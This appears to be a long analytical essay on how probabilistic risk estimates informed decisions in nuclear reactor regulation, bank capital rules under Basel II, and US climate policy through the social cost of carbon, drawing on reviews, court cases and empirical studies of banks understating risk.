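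Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, so his estimate was mostly judgement. The AEC nevertheless began to use the study in its defence. That September, Rasmussen told Congress he expected the study to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The AEC also added a note to its environmental impact statements saying the study would address the probability of the most severe accidents. In Boswell's terms, this was substantiating use, although the study did not yet have a result to cite.

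### A surprising result and a reassuring summary

The draft of the study, known as WASH-1400, appeared in August 1974. It put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, about 60 times the traditional figure of one in a million. The AEC had concentrated on dramatic events, such as the rupture of a large pipe or the reactor vessel, but Rasmussen's team unexpectedly found that more of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures.

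The AEC's own regulatory staff called the study "a significant breakthrough" but judged its core-melt figure to be substantially too high (Atomic Energy Commission, 1974). The staff also found errors that made reactors look too safe, which suggests they were not just trying to talk down an embarrassing result. By using medians instead of means, for example, the study team had made accident sequences look about half as likely as they should.

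The staff also thought that the team had dismissed earthquakes too quickly. The team estimated that the annual probability of an earthquake stronger than a plant's design limit was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and that an earthquake at the limit had between a 1 in 10 and a 1 in 100 chance of leading to a meltdown. Multiplying the two higher figures gives one meltdown in 100,000 years, about a sixth of the total meltdown rate in the draft. More broadly, the staff warned that, without much experience of accidents, a calculation is "only as good as human imagination has permitted".

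The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work after Congress abolished the AEC, published the final version, the *Reactor Safety Study*, in 1975. The study put the probability of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By this estimate, 100 reactors would have about a 14% chance of at least one core melt over 30 years. There was too little operating experience to test this estimate well. American commercial reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel, but they would have had a two in three chance of such a record even if the true rate were 1 in 500 per reactor per year.

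The executive summary was nonetheless reassuring, mainly because the team expected most core melts to kill nobody. The team estimated that an accident would cause ten or more early deaths only once in 3 million years of operation, so fewer than one core melt in 100 would be that deadly. The summary compared the risk from 100 reactors with the risks from aircraft, fires, dams and hurricanes. It gave a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident as 1 in 5 billion per year, and rated an accident that killed 1,000 people about as likely as a meteorite strike that killed as many. The comparisons grew out of a section that Ramey had wanted for its public relations value.

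These comparisons counted only deaths soon after the accident, because the team had no matching data on later illness from other kinds of disaster. For an accident with a probability of one in a million, the team expected fewer than ten early deaths but 170 extra cancers a year, or about 5,000 in total if that rate lasted for 30 years. The summary gave the cancer figure in a later table, next to the 17,000 cancers a year that would be normal in the exposed population.

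### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained about the summary, and in 1977 the NRC set up a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In the *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the general method but criticised the calculations, the summary and the way Rasmussen's team had handled critics. In January 1979 the NRC's chairman sent Congress the commission's response, which said the group had found that the summary was "a poor description of the contents of the report" and could give readers misplaced confidence (Hendrie, 1979). Lewis told the NRC that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should never have been attached to the study.

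The group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed that the margins of error were far too narrow. The study's team had too little data, could not quantify common-cause failures properly and had used some questionable statistics. Lewis said on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that he had no reason to think the risk was overstated or understated. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a response based on the electricity industry's own reviews, argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but agreed that the error bars were too small, by a factor of 13.

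In 1975, the NRC called the study an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk. In January 1979, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Staff could still use the probabilities to compare alternative designs if they took the group's criticisms into account. The NRC also supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment where the data were good enough.

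A comparison can be more trustworthy than the numbers it is based on, as the pumps show. Suppose engineers could either add a third identical pump or halve the share of failures with a common cause by replacing one of the two pumps with a different make.

| Design | 1 in 100 fail, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 50 fail, 5% of failures shared | 1 in 100 fail, none shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical pumps | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 730 | 1 in 10,000 |
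| Three identical pumps | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Two pumps of different makes | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 10,000 |

If each pump fails 1 time in 50 instead of 1 in 100, every absolute figure in the example with shared failures is wrong by a factor of two or more, but the engineers would still be right to buy a different make. An error that affects all the designs alike may do no harm to the comparison. The ranking can reverse, however, if the engineers misjudge how many failures have a shared cause. If fewer than about 2% do, the third pump becomes the better choice. The NRC therefore allowed comparisons only between cases similar enough that gaps in the data would not matter.

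### Three Mile Island

The NRC's statement could have ended the use of the method. Wellock quotes Murley's recollection that the decision "had a chilling effect on the staff" in *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history for the NRC's website. Two months after the statement, in March 1979, an accident destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It involved a small loss of coolant and operator mistakes, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the risk of a meltdown.

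One accident could not confirm a rate of 1 in 20,000, but it was strong evidence against a rate of 1 in a million, because a single meltdown over any few years of operation is about 50 times as likely at the higher rate. The accident gave stronger support to the team's finding about causes, which regulators could act on without trusting the overall figure.

The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982, the NRC's chairman was calling it important to licensing, new rules, reactor design and priorities for research and inspection. When the NRC updated the study in the late 1980s, it convened a committee of national and international experts to review the new version. This review addressed one of the Lewis group's main complaints.

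WASH-1400 was used both to justify decisions and to inform them. Commissioners backed it hoping for good publicity, and officials quoted its most reassuring comparisons to the public. Engineers used its fault trees to find weaknesses that their existing rules had missed. Most of the evidence that the method changed decisions comes from the regulator and its own historian, though he is frank about the Atomic Energy Commission's motives. His account also shows that a study commissioned for reassurance can produce an unwelcome result if the people doing it are free to follow their calculations.

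### Do accidents discredit the calculations?

Companies continued to calculate absolute probabilities. Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, cite Westinghouse's figure for its AP1000 reactor of one core melt in 2.4 million years of operation. They argue that nobody can know this, because there will never be enough AP1000s to test the figure, so engineers have to infer it from tests and models of a very complicated machine. When the claimed probability is so small, even a slight flaw in the models can matter.

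A probability should also account for doubt about the calculation that produced it. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that the AP1000 figure is right, and thinks the true rate is 1 in 20,000 if it is wrong. The weighted average is about 1 in 97,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 20% chance that the calculation is wrong.

Regulators predict that airliners will be extremely reliable, and years of flying have shown these predictions to be about right. Downer attributes this accuracy to long experience with many nearly identical aircraft and to manufacturers' habit of changing designs slowly. Reactors are too few and too varied to provide the same experience.

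In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer (2013) asked why the meltdowns did so little damage to the credibility of nuclear risk assessment. He found that experts and journalists explained the accident away in four ways.

Some said that the assessment had not failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. Downer replies that predicting such hazards is part of the assessment. Others said that the failure was unique to old reactors or to Japan, but 23 American reactors had the same basic design, and American regulators had repeatedly approved it. Many blamed people for breaking the rules. Downer accepts that some did, but argues that a realistic calculation should account for this. The remaining explanation was that experts had found the errors and would fix them.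 Downer replies that nobody can know how many other errors remain.

He concedes that each explanation contains some truth, which makes his argument hard to test. Regulators who had learned from an accident might well say the same things as regulators who were protecting their reputation, so their later actions are better evidence. After Fukushima, the NRC found that its assessments gave too little weight to threats to emergency generators, and it began to revise those assessments. It then licensed two new reactors in Georgia without a binding commitment to make the changes that came out of its review, and its chairman voted against the licences for that reason.

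Collins (2022), in *Is Nuclear Power Safe?*, defends the engineers. He argues that every collapsed bridge or dam, like a nuclear accident, proves that somebody's safety assessment was wrong, and that engineers respond by investigating the causes and improving the next design. The United States has recorded 1,645 dam failures since 1848. The 1975 failures of Banqiao and other dams in China killed an estimated 230,000 people, yet nobody concluded that engineers should stop building dams. Collins sees no reason to treat this learning process as an excuse when the accident is nuclear, and he thinks people can judge a risk only by weighing it against the benefits.

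This is a good answer to the suggestion that explaining an accident is a sign of bad faith. It does not show that the probabilities are accurate, and Collins agrees that they have not been. He puts the historical rate of meltdowns at more than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, over a hundred times the rate claimed for new reactors. The comparison is a little unfair to the new designs, since none of them has had a meltdown. The historical rate is also at least twice the 1 in 20,000 estimated in WASH-1400, but it includes reactors at Windscale in Britain and Chernobyl in Ukraine that were very different from the American ones Rasmussen studied. The record therefore fits the WASH-1400 estimate much better than the older estimate of one in a million.

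How much this uncertainty matters depends on the decision. An engineer choosing which valve to replace first needs only a ranking, which may be correct even if the absolute figures are far off. Officials deciding whether to allow a reactor at Indian Point, 35 miles north of Manhattan, need to know roughly how likely a meltdown is.

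## What did banks do when their own risk models set their capital?

Bank regulators use estimates of a bank's risk to decide how much capital it must have. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, and it absorbs losses before depositors and other creditors lose anything. From 2007, international rules called Basel II let large banks estimate much of their own risk, and a higher estimate meant a higher capital requirement.

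A bank profited if its own risk estimate was low, because capital is expensive and a bank that needs less of it can lend more or pay larger dividends. AI developers who assess their own models have a similar interest in the result. But in bank lending, unlike in nuclear power or AI, researchers can compare hundreds of thousands of estimates with what happened afterwards.

### From a default estimate to a capital requirement

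A borrower's probability of default is the chance that it will fail to meet its debts within the next year. Under the earlier rules, Basel I, banks had to hold capital worth 8% of almost any company loan, whatever the borrower's probability of default. This gave banks a reason to lend to riskier companies, since those loans earned more interest but required no more capital. Basel II let a bank keep a version of this standard approach or, with its supervisor's approval, use its own estimates of default probability.

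The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) sets out the calculation. Banks should cover the losses they expect in an average year from interest and reserves. Capital is for unexpected losses, and there should be enough of it for all but the worst year in 1,000. The first step is to convert the bank's estimate for an average year (PD) into a default probability for that very bad year:

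stressed PD = N[(G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)]

N is the standard normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability, and G is its inverse. R measures how strongly borrowers' finances move together. Regulators set R, so the bank supplies only the probability of default (PD).

Suppose a bank estimates a company's probability of default at 0.38%. R is then about 0.22, and the stressed probability is 8.3%. In the simpler version of the rules, regulators assume that the bank loses 45% of an unsecured loan when the borrower defaults, so the stressed loss is 3.7% of the loan. Subtracting the expected loss of 0.17% leaves about 3.6%. An adjustment for the length of the loan and a general scaling factor raise the capital requirement to 5.2%, or €5.2 million on a loan of €100 million. If the bank had reported a probability of 0.54%, it would have needed €6.1 million.

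### Defaults among German borrowers

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) studies 1,603 German banks, 45 of which chose to use their own estimates. Germany introduced the new approach gradually, which made an unusually good comparison possible. Each of the 45 banks moved its loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, the bank estimated default probabilities for all its portfolios, but only the estimates for approved portfolios affected its capital.

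The researchers examined loans of at least €1.5 million between 2008 and 2012. In the approved portfolios, the banks estimated an average default rate of 1.8%, but 2.6% of the loans defaulted within a year. In the portfolios still awaiting approval, they estimated 2.6%, and 2.2% defaulted. The financial crisis doesn't explain the difference, since both groups of loans went through it and the estimates for approved portfolios were too low in every year, including the recovery.

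The two groups might have contained different kinds of companies, so Behn and colleagues also looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once. A probability of default describes the company, not the loan, so both banks should have reported about the same figure. For the same company in the same year, the estimated probability was 22% to 29% lower when it affected the bank's capital.

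The shortfall was greatest among the loans that banks rated safest. A small cut in the risk estimate saves the most capital on these loans.

| Reported probability of default (each row is a quarter of the loans) | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital per €100 of unsecured loan, using reported probabilities | Capital per €100, using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Almost 10 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
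| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

By this calculation, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for the unsecured part of these loans, 76% more than the rules required. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower probabilities of default for the same company than better capitalised banks did.

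Risk estimates were too low mostly for new loans. The banks do not seem to have lowered old estimates once a portfolio was approved, a change that supervisors would probably have noticed. This pattern fits a more innocent explanation, the winner's curse. When several banks compete for a borrower, the bank with the most optimistic estimate is most likely to make the loan, so estimates for new loans will be too low on average even if every bank is honest.

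### What the banks charged

The banks charged an average interest rate of 8.8% in the approved portfolios and 7.9% in the others. The rate was also higher in the approved portfolios when the researchers compared loans to the same company in the same year. If the banks had believed the low estimates they gave their supervisors, they should have been willing to charge less. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew these loans were risky, which the winner's curse would not explain.

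This evidence is weaker than the evidence from defaults. The researchers had to infer interest rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for fewer than 12,000 of their roughly 297,000 observations. Rates also depend on more than the individual borrower's risk, such as how likely borrowers are to default together. The researchers doubt that this explains the gap, because approved loans defaulted more often in both good and bad years.

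Rigid rules are another possible explanation. Supervisors might question a bank that often overrode its approved model, but loan officers could change an interest rate whenever they learned something new. If rigidity were the problem, giving banks more freedom should have helped, but capital requirements were lower and losses were higher under the version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. This comparison uses simple averages, and there were too few data for a more careful one.

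In the United States, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the default probabilities that 15 large banks reported between 2010 and 2013 for loans that several of them shared. On average, one bank's estimates were 25% below the median for the same loan, and another's were 69% above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower probabilities. Across whole portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point, enough to change the capital requirement on a typical loan by about a third.

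The median estimate may itself be wrong, so this study cannot show which banks were right. A bank that is relaxed about risk might hold little capital and also sincerely believe its borrowers are safe. But the pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, and it was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and not yet using the estimates to set their capital, though they could expect to do so later.

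Prices again suggest that banks left something out of their reports. At banks with less capital, the reported probabilities of default explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. Optimism alone does not explain this, because an optimistic bank should still charge more to the borrowers it considers riskier. Only eight banks had enough loans for the test, and the result was weaker when the researchers grouped the data differently.

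The two studies differ on which loans banks misreported most, with the safest loans misreported most in Germany and the riskier ones in the United States. Both teams attribute their result to the shape of the capital formula. Behn and colleagues argue that banks understate the risk of safe loans because a small change in those estimates saves a lot of capital, while Plosser and Santos argue that risky loans need a bigger change to save the same amount. Because the formula is used to explain opposite results, neither result gives that explanation much support. The stronger evidence is the studies' shared finding that banks with less capital reported less risk.

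### Trading losses

Banks usually measure the risk of the shares, bonds and other assets they trade by value-at-risk, a loss they should rarely exceed. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $50 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. Under the rules, the bank would multiply this by √10 to get a ten-day figure of $158 million, then multiply that by at least three, so it would need at least $474 million of capital.

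*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) counted the days, called exceptions, when trading losses exceeded the reported value-at-risk at 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. A good model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks' models were too cautious in calm years, averaging 0.09 in 2002–2006 and 0.15 in 2010–2013, and failed in the crisis, averaging 1.52 in 2007–2009. Because these errors partly offset each other, the average for the whole period was 0.54, close to what a good model should produce.

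Models built in good faith could have failed in this way, because banks typically estimated price movements from the previous one to three years of data, and the years before 2007 had been calm. To account for this, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity (its shareholders' funds) fell by one standard deviation, the next quarter had 1.17 more exceptions, or days when the bank's losses exceeded its value-at-risk. A bank that takes bigger risks because it is in trouble should report a higher value-at-risk, but its losses should still exceed that figure on only one day in 100.

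The banks that lost capital in the crisis may also have had the worst models. To test this, the researchers used a rule that puts a bank under closer supervision after its fifth exception in a year. By then the bank has already faced much of the penalty for being caught, so it has less to lose from another exception. Banks just past the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the following quarter as banks just short of it. The researchers think it unlikely that model quality would change so abruptly at the threshold. However, the test is not conclusive, because a bank with five recent exceptions may just be in a bad spell.

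Later work supports the general finding. Sizova found underreporting in a larger hand-collected dataset. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova examined modelling choices, including how many years of past prices to use, and found that banks with little equity chose less conservative methods. A short price history can innocently produce a low risk estimate, but sometimes the bank has chosen to use one.

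### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase changed one of its risk models shortly before a well-known trading loss in 2012. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies default. The positions were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale.

According to a US Senate subcommittee's March 2013 report on the trades, the office's growing risk pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million in January 2012. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the office waited for approval of a new model. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's value-at-risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the office had not halved its positions. Its traders then made those positions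 much larger. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

The office had argued that the old model overstated its risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new one. JPMorgan's own inquiry later found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and contained a calculation error that made prices look less volatile than they were. Part of the fall in estimated risk may have been a mistake. But the new figure solved the office's problem with the limit, so its staff had little reason to look for an error.

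Even the higher figure would not have indicated the size of the eventual loss. Value-at-risk is a daily loss that a bank expects to exceed only rarely. It does not measure how much the bank could lose on those rare days, or over several months.

### Which numbers can regulators check?

Regulators can backtest a daily value-at-risk by counting exceptions, the days when a bank's losses exceed it. At the 99% level, a bank should have about 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days. Up to four a year puts it in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. If the days are independent, a bank with an accurate model has an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in any year, while a bank that has exceptions on 3% of days has an 87% chance.

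Failing the test raises a bank's multiplier from three to at most four. Suppose the bank with a true value-at-risk of $50 million reports $35 million. If its daily results follow a normal distribution, it will have about 13 exceptions a year and end up in the red zone. With the highest multiplier it needs $443 million of capital, still less than the $474 million it would have needed if it had reported the true figure. The multiplier alone therefore can't deter a bank from understating its risk by more than a quarter. A bank that is caught also faces closer supervision, but that comes later, and a bank short of capital may care more about this quarter.

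Default probabilities are harder to check because each loan gives only one result a year. If a bank puts the probability at 0.06% for each of 200 loans and the true figure is 0.53%, there is still about a one in three chance that none default in a given year. The error becomes obvious only when somebody combines many portfolios. In the safest quarter of the German loans, the banks' estimates implied roughly 36 defaults in about 60,000 observations, but there were about 315. Supervisors had hundreds of models to review, assessed them one at a time, and did not see the interest rates.

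Nobody can check the standard behind the capital formula by counting bank failures. A bank with enough capital for all but one year in 1,000 has a 99% chance of surviving ten years, compared with 90% for a bank with enough for all but one year in 100. Collecting the equivalent of 250 days of backtesting would take centuries, and adding more banks helps less than it seems to because a deep recession hits them all together.

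*99.9%*, a study of Basel II, points out that only a quarter to a half of the required capital had to be of a kind that absorbs losses. It estimates that this part would cover a typical bank's unexpected losses with a probability of only 95% to 99%, so a bank might fail as often as once in 20 years. This estimate also comes from a model, but it shows that the advertised 99.9% depended on a generous definition of capital.

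### A floor under the models

Regulators expected some trouble from the start. The Basel Committee (2003), the group of national supervisors that wrote the rules, planned to stop capital requirements based on banks' models from falling below 90% of the old requirements in the first year and 80% in the second. In the final rules, the Committee said it was prepared to keep such floors beyond 2009 if problems emerged.

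In 2017 the committee agreed on a permanent floor that stops a bank's models from reducing its total capital requirement below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. The same package raised the minimum default probability a bank may use and gave banks less freedom in making their estimates. Governments have been slow to apply these rules. European Union law sets the floor at 55% for 2026 and raises it in steps to 72.5% in 2030, and Britain chose to start in January 2027. The EU also postponed new rules for trading risk until 2027, which left the older system of value-at-risk and multipliers in place for 2026.

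Suppose the standard approach requires €10 billion of capital and the bank's models give €6 billion. A floor of 72.5% of the standard requirement means the bank needs €7.25 billion. Lowering its estimates further wouldn't reduce that amount, so the bank has no reason to do it. But any estimate below the floor leads to the same requirement, whether it is accurate or dishonest, so a bank that really is that safe must still hold €7.25 billion.

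Behn and colleagues found that the approved models were slightly better than the others at distinguishing which borrowers would default, even though their probabilities were too low overall. Supervisors had approved the better models first. As with the reactor studies, the models' rankings were more reliable than the probabilities themselves. The 45 banks also increased their lending by about 9% relative to other banks. As regulators had intended, they lent more especially to companies with low estimated probabilities of default, but these were the companies whose risk the banks understated most.

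Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of outright fraud, and they did not assess whether the extra lending was worth the thinner protection against losses. They favour simpler rules that leave banks less discretion. They also doubt that models written by supervisors would solve the problem, since banks would adjust to those too. A floor is one such simpler rule, but when it determines a bank's capital requirement, choosing safer borrowers lowers that requirement less than it would under the bank's own models. Basel I had the same fault, which the models were supposed to correct.

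## Did the social cost of carbon change climate policy?

The social cost of carbon is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments use it to count climate damage when they weigh a policy's costs and benefits. If an efficiency standard would prevent a million tonnes of emissions and the social cost of carbon is $50 a tonne, officials can add $50 million to the standard's benefits.

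Most climate damage lies decades or centuries ahead, so nobody can check the social cost of carbon against actual outcomes the way researchers checked banks' default estimates. The official American figure has ranged from $1 to $190, and its history is unusually easy to trace because successive administrations published their assumptions.

### From a tonne of carbon to a price

GAO's *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the calculation. An analyst first projects population, economic growth and emissions, as far as 2300 for the US estimate. A model then estimates the resulting concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, the warming it causes, and the damage from that warming in dollars. The analyst runs the model again with slightly higher emissions in one year. The difference in damage between the two runs is the harm from the extra emissions.

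The last step is discounting, which converts future damage into a value today. At a discount rate of r per year, damage of D dollars in t years is worth

D / (1 + r)^t

today. At 2%, $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth about $138. At 3% it is worth $52, and at 7% about $1. Raising the rate from 2% to 7% therefore has the same effect on this damage as making it 120 times smaller.

Climate science cannot settle which discount rate to use. White House guidance from 2003 told agencies to use both 3% and 7% for regulations in general. The 3% was roughly what savers had earned on long-term government debt after inflation, and the 7% was the average pre-tax return on private capital. Using 7% tests whether society would do better to invest the money elsewhere, while a lower rate suits the question of how much people today should give up for people not yet born. The guidance allowed agencies to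 test lower rates when a rule affected later generations.

The damage step also depends on judgement. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) contains the first full government-wide estimate, an average from the DICE, PAGE and FUND models. The group chose common inputs for economic growth, emissions, discounting and the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide. It left the rest, including how much a given amount of warming harms the economy, to the models' developers. For a tonne emitted in 2010, the average was $21 at a discount rate of 3%, $35 at 2.5% and $5 at 5%.

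### The official figure since 2010

The social cost of carbon rises with the year of emission and with inflation, so the figures below are all for a tonne emitted in 2020, in roughly 2020 dollars.

| Year of estimate | President | Main figure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Obama | $32 | First full estimate: worldwide damage, 3% |
| 2013 | Obama | $51 | Newer versions of the same models |
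| 2017 | Trump | $7 at 3%, $1 at 7% | Damage within the United States only; 7% rate added |
| 2021 | Biden | $51 | Return to the earlier estimate |
| 2023 | Biden | $190 | 2% rate; new climate, damage and population research |
| 2025 | Trump | None | Government-wide figure abolished |

Of the changes to the estimate, the 2013 increase owed the least to politics. The working group did not change its own assumptions, including the discount rates. The increase came from changes that the models' developers had made to the models in published research.

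In March 2017, President Trump disbanded the group and told agencies to follow the 2003 guidance. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then reran the same models with two changes. Counting only damage within the United States cut the figure from about $50 to $7, and raising the discount rate to 7% cut it to about $1. EPA used the new values that October, when it proposed to repeal the Clean Power Plan, which limited emissions from power stations. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA's Proposal to Repeal the Clean Power Plan*, both changes contributed to EPA's new finding that the benefits of repeal would exceed its costs in most cases. The lower figure supported a policy that the president had already chosen, since the order that withdrew the old estimates had also told agencies to review climate rules and rescind some of them.

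President Biden reversed the change just as quickly. He gave a new Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases 30 days to publish interim values, and it reused the last Obama-era estimates, adjusted for inflation. Its *Technical Support Document* (2021) acknowledges that these values probably understated the damage.

EPA published the full revision in its *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which put the figure at $190 using new population and emissions projections, a different climate model and three newer estimates of damage. National Review's *How Does One-Third the CO2 Emissions Cause Three Times the Climate Damage?* (2023) criticized EPA for not explaining how much each change contributed, even though EPA's projected emissions were less than a third of the earlier ones.

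Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% multiplied the estimated social cost of carbon by about 2.4, and all other changes multiplied it by about 1.6. Going from 3% to 2.5% raises the old estimate from $51 to $76, and going from 2.5% to 2% raises the new one from $120 to $190. At 2.5%, a rate both sets of estimates include, the other changes raised the value from $76 to $120. The split is approximate because EPA's new discount rates fall over time, whereas the old ones were constant.

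EPA based the lower rate on evidence about market interest rates and on advice that the National Academies gave in 2017, before Biden took office. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), the economist Maureen Cropper called the new report "a huge advance". She had co-chaired the committee that gave the 2017 advice, so her approval was not surprising.

In 2025 the second Trump administration abolished the social cost of carbon. In *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*, Clark (2025) told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly required, and not to put a dollar value on emissions even when they had to count them. Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, argued that the uncertainties were too great and that the figures would mislead the public. Michael Greenstone, an economist who worked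 on the original estimate, told Friedman that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy.

Uncertainty is a good reason to publish a range of estimates. Leaving carbon out of the total has the same effect as pricing it at zero, which is a far more confident estimate than any of the models supports.

The administration then targeted the regulations themselves. In February 2026 it repealed the 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for much of EPA's climate regulation. The White House still put a dollar value on the savings, and NTD's *Trump Admin Repeals Obama-Era Finding for Climate Regulation* (2026) quotes its press secretary's claim that the repeal would save Americans $1.3 trillion. By August, the next major step faced a possible delay, as Chemnick (2026) reported in *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*.

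Politics clearly changed the estimate in 2017 and 2021, when the science in the models stayed the same. The argument for counting only domestic damage is that most American regulations affect mainly Americans, and agencies usually count only those effects. Others argue for counting global damage because carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever people emit it, and Americans benefit when other countries cut their emissions. People on either side can sincerely believe their argument even if it also produces a number that suits them.

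### Rules with and without the figure

In *Does the Social Cost of Carbon Matter?*, Hahn and Ritz (2015) examined whether the figure changed policy. They searched for major federal rules that used the social cost of carbon between May 2008 and April 2013, and found 36 with complete estimates of costs and benefits. Some covered several kinds of product, so the 36 rules contained 53 policies, ranging from standards for electric motors to limits on refinery pollution. For each policy, they took the agency's own estimate of net benefits (benefits minus costs) and subtracted the part that came from carbon dioxide.

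Including the social cost of carbon did not change whether benefits exceeded costs for any of the 53 policies. Fifty had positive net benefits with or without carbon, and three had negative net benefits either way. EPA seems to have adopted those three because the law required limits on hazardous pollutants. Carbon accounted for about 14% of net benefits on average and as much as 70% in one case. Even the three rules aimed specifically at climate change, all of them vehicle standards, had positive net benefits without carbon because of the fuel they would save.

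Even when a policy is better than doing nothing, the social cost of carbon could affect how strict it should be. Suppose a strict efficiency standard costs $30 million more than a mild one, saves an extra $20 million of energy and prevents an extra 200,000 tonnes of emissions. The strict standard is better if the social cost of carbon is above $50 a tonne. Officials using the main figures in the table would choose the mild standard in 2010 and 2017, and the strict one in 2013, 2021 and 2023. If both standards save money overall, comparing each only with no standard would miss this effect.

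Hahn and Ritz could compare the options for 43 policies. Including the social cost of carbon changed which option had the highest net benefits for 12 of them, and agencies chose the new top option for six of those 12, though possibly for other reasons. Agencies do not have to choose the option with the highest net benefits, and for 18 of the 43 policies they didn't.

To estimate the effect on decisions, Hahn and Ritz calculated how much being ranked first seemed to raise an option's chance of being chosen. Agencies chose the top-ranked option 58% of the time. With an average of 4.7 options, each of the others had about an 11% chance, a difference of 47 percentage points. Including the social cost of carbon changed the top-ranked option in 28% of cases, and multiplying the two figures gives an estimate that it changed about 13% of decisions.

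This estimate is rough because it treats the whole advantage of top-ranked options as an effect of the ranking, although an agency might calculate net benefits after choosing an option. Most of the 43 policies came from the Department of Energy, because the other agencies rarely published enough about the options they rejected. The social cost of carbon might also have influenced which options agencies considered, although Hahn and Ritz found no discussion of this in the rules.

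They also took the agencies' other numbers as given, and those numbers may have made the policies look too good. If fuel savings were valued at zero, which they call an extreme assumption, the social cost of carbon would have been decisive for one of the seven policies that relied on them.

Agencies may have started with rules that saved money anyway, in which case the social cost of carbon would matter more once they ran out of such rules. Hahn and Ritz also suggest that the executive branch liked the figure because it gave the appearance of acting on climate change, and that Congress tolerated it because it had little effect. In Boswell's terms, that would be legitimising use. The evidence fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the possibility that officials thought carbon belonged in the calculation and found that it seldom changed the decision.

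### What judges required

Agencies began to use the social cost of carbon regularly after a court faulted a rule for leaving it out. In 2006 the Department of Transportation issued a fuel economy rule that put no value on lower emissions. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent the rule back in 2008. The judges accepted that estimates varied widely but said the value was "certainly not zero".

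The ruling did not set a value for the damage from carbon emissions. According to GAO, agencies then picked values between $0 and $159 a tonne. In one rule, the Department of Transportation used $2 for damage within the United States and $33 for damage worldwide. The Department of Energy used a range that started at zero. Agencies had to produce a number but could choose one that hardly mattered, which was one reason the government set up the working group.

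Later judges looked more closely at how agencies used the figure. In 2014 a federal court in Colorado set aside approvals for the expansion of a coal mine. The Forest Service had counted the economic benefits of the coal but dropped the social cost of carbon from its final analysis, saying it could not quantify the damage. In response to the ruling, the agency included an estimate in a new analysis, but in 2016 it again opened the area to mining.

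In 2020 a court in California struck down the first Trump administration's weaker limits on methane leaks from oil and gas wells on public land, partly because officials' estimate of the damage from methane counted only harm within the United States. The ruling's effect was short-lived, because a court in Wyoming struck down the original, stricter limits three months later.

Opponents of regulation also challenged the Biden administration's $51 estimate in court. In February 2022 a judge in Louisiana barred the administration from using it, but an appeals court suspended the order within weeks.

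An agency can therefore end up using a number it does not believe in, as long as a judge is willing to require one and the agency is willing to comply. Both became less likely in 2025. The Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies over environmental reviews. Where an appeals court had required a dollar value, Clark's memo advised agencies to ask the Justice Department about "nonacquiescence", which means declining to follow a ruling in other cases.

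### Do the models create false knowledge?

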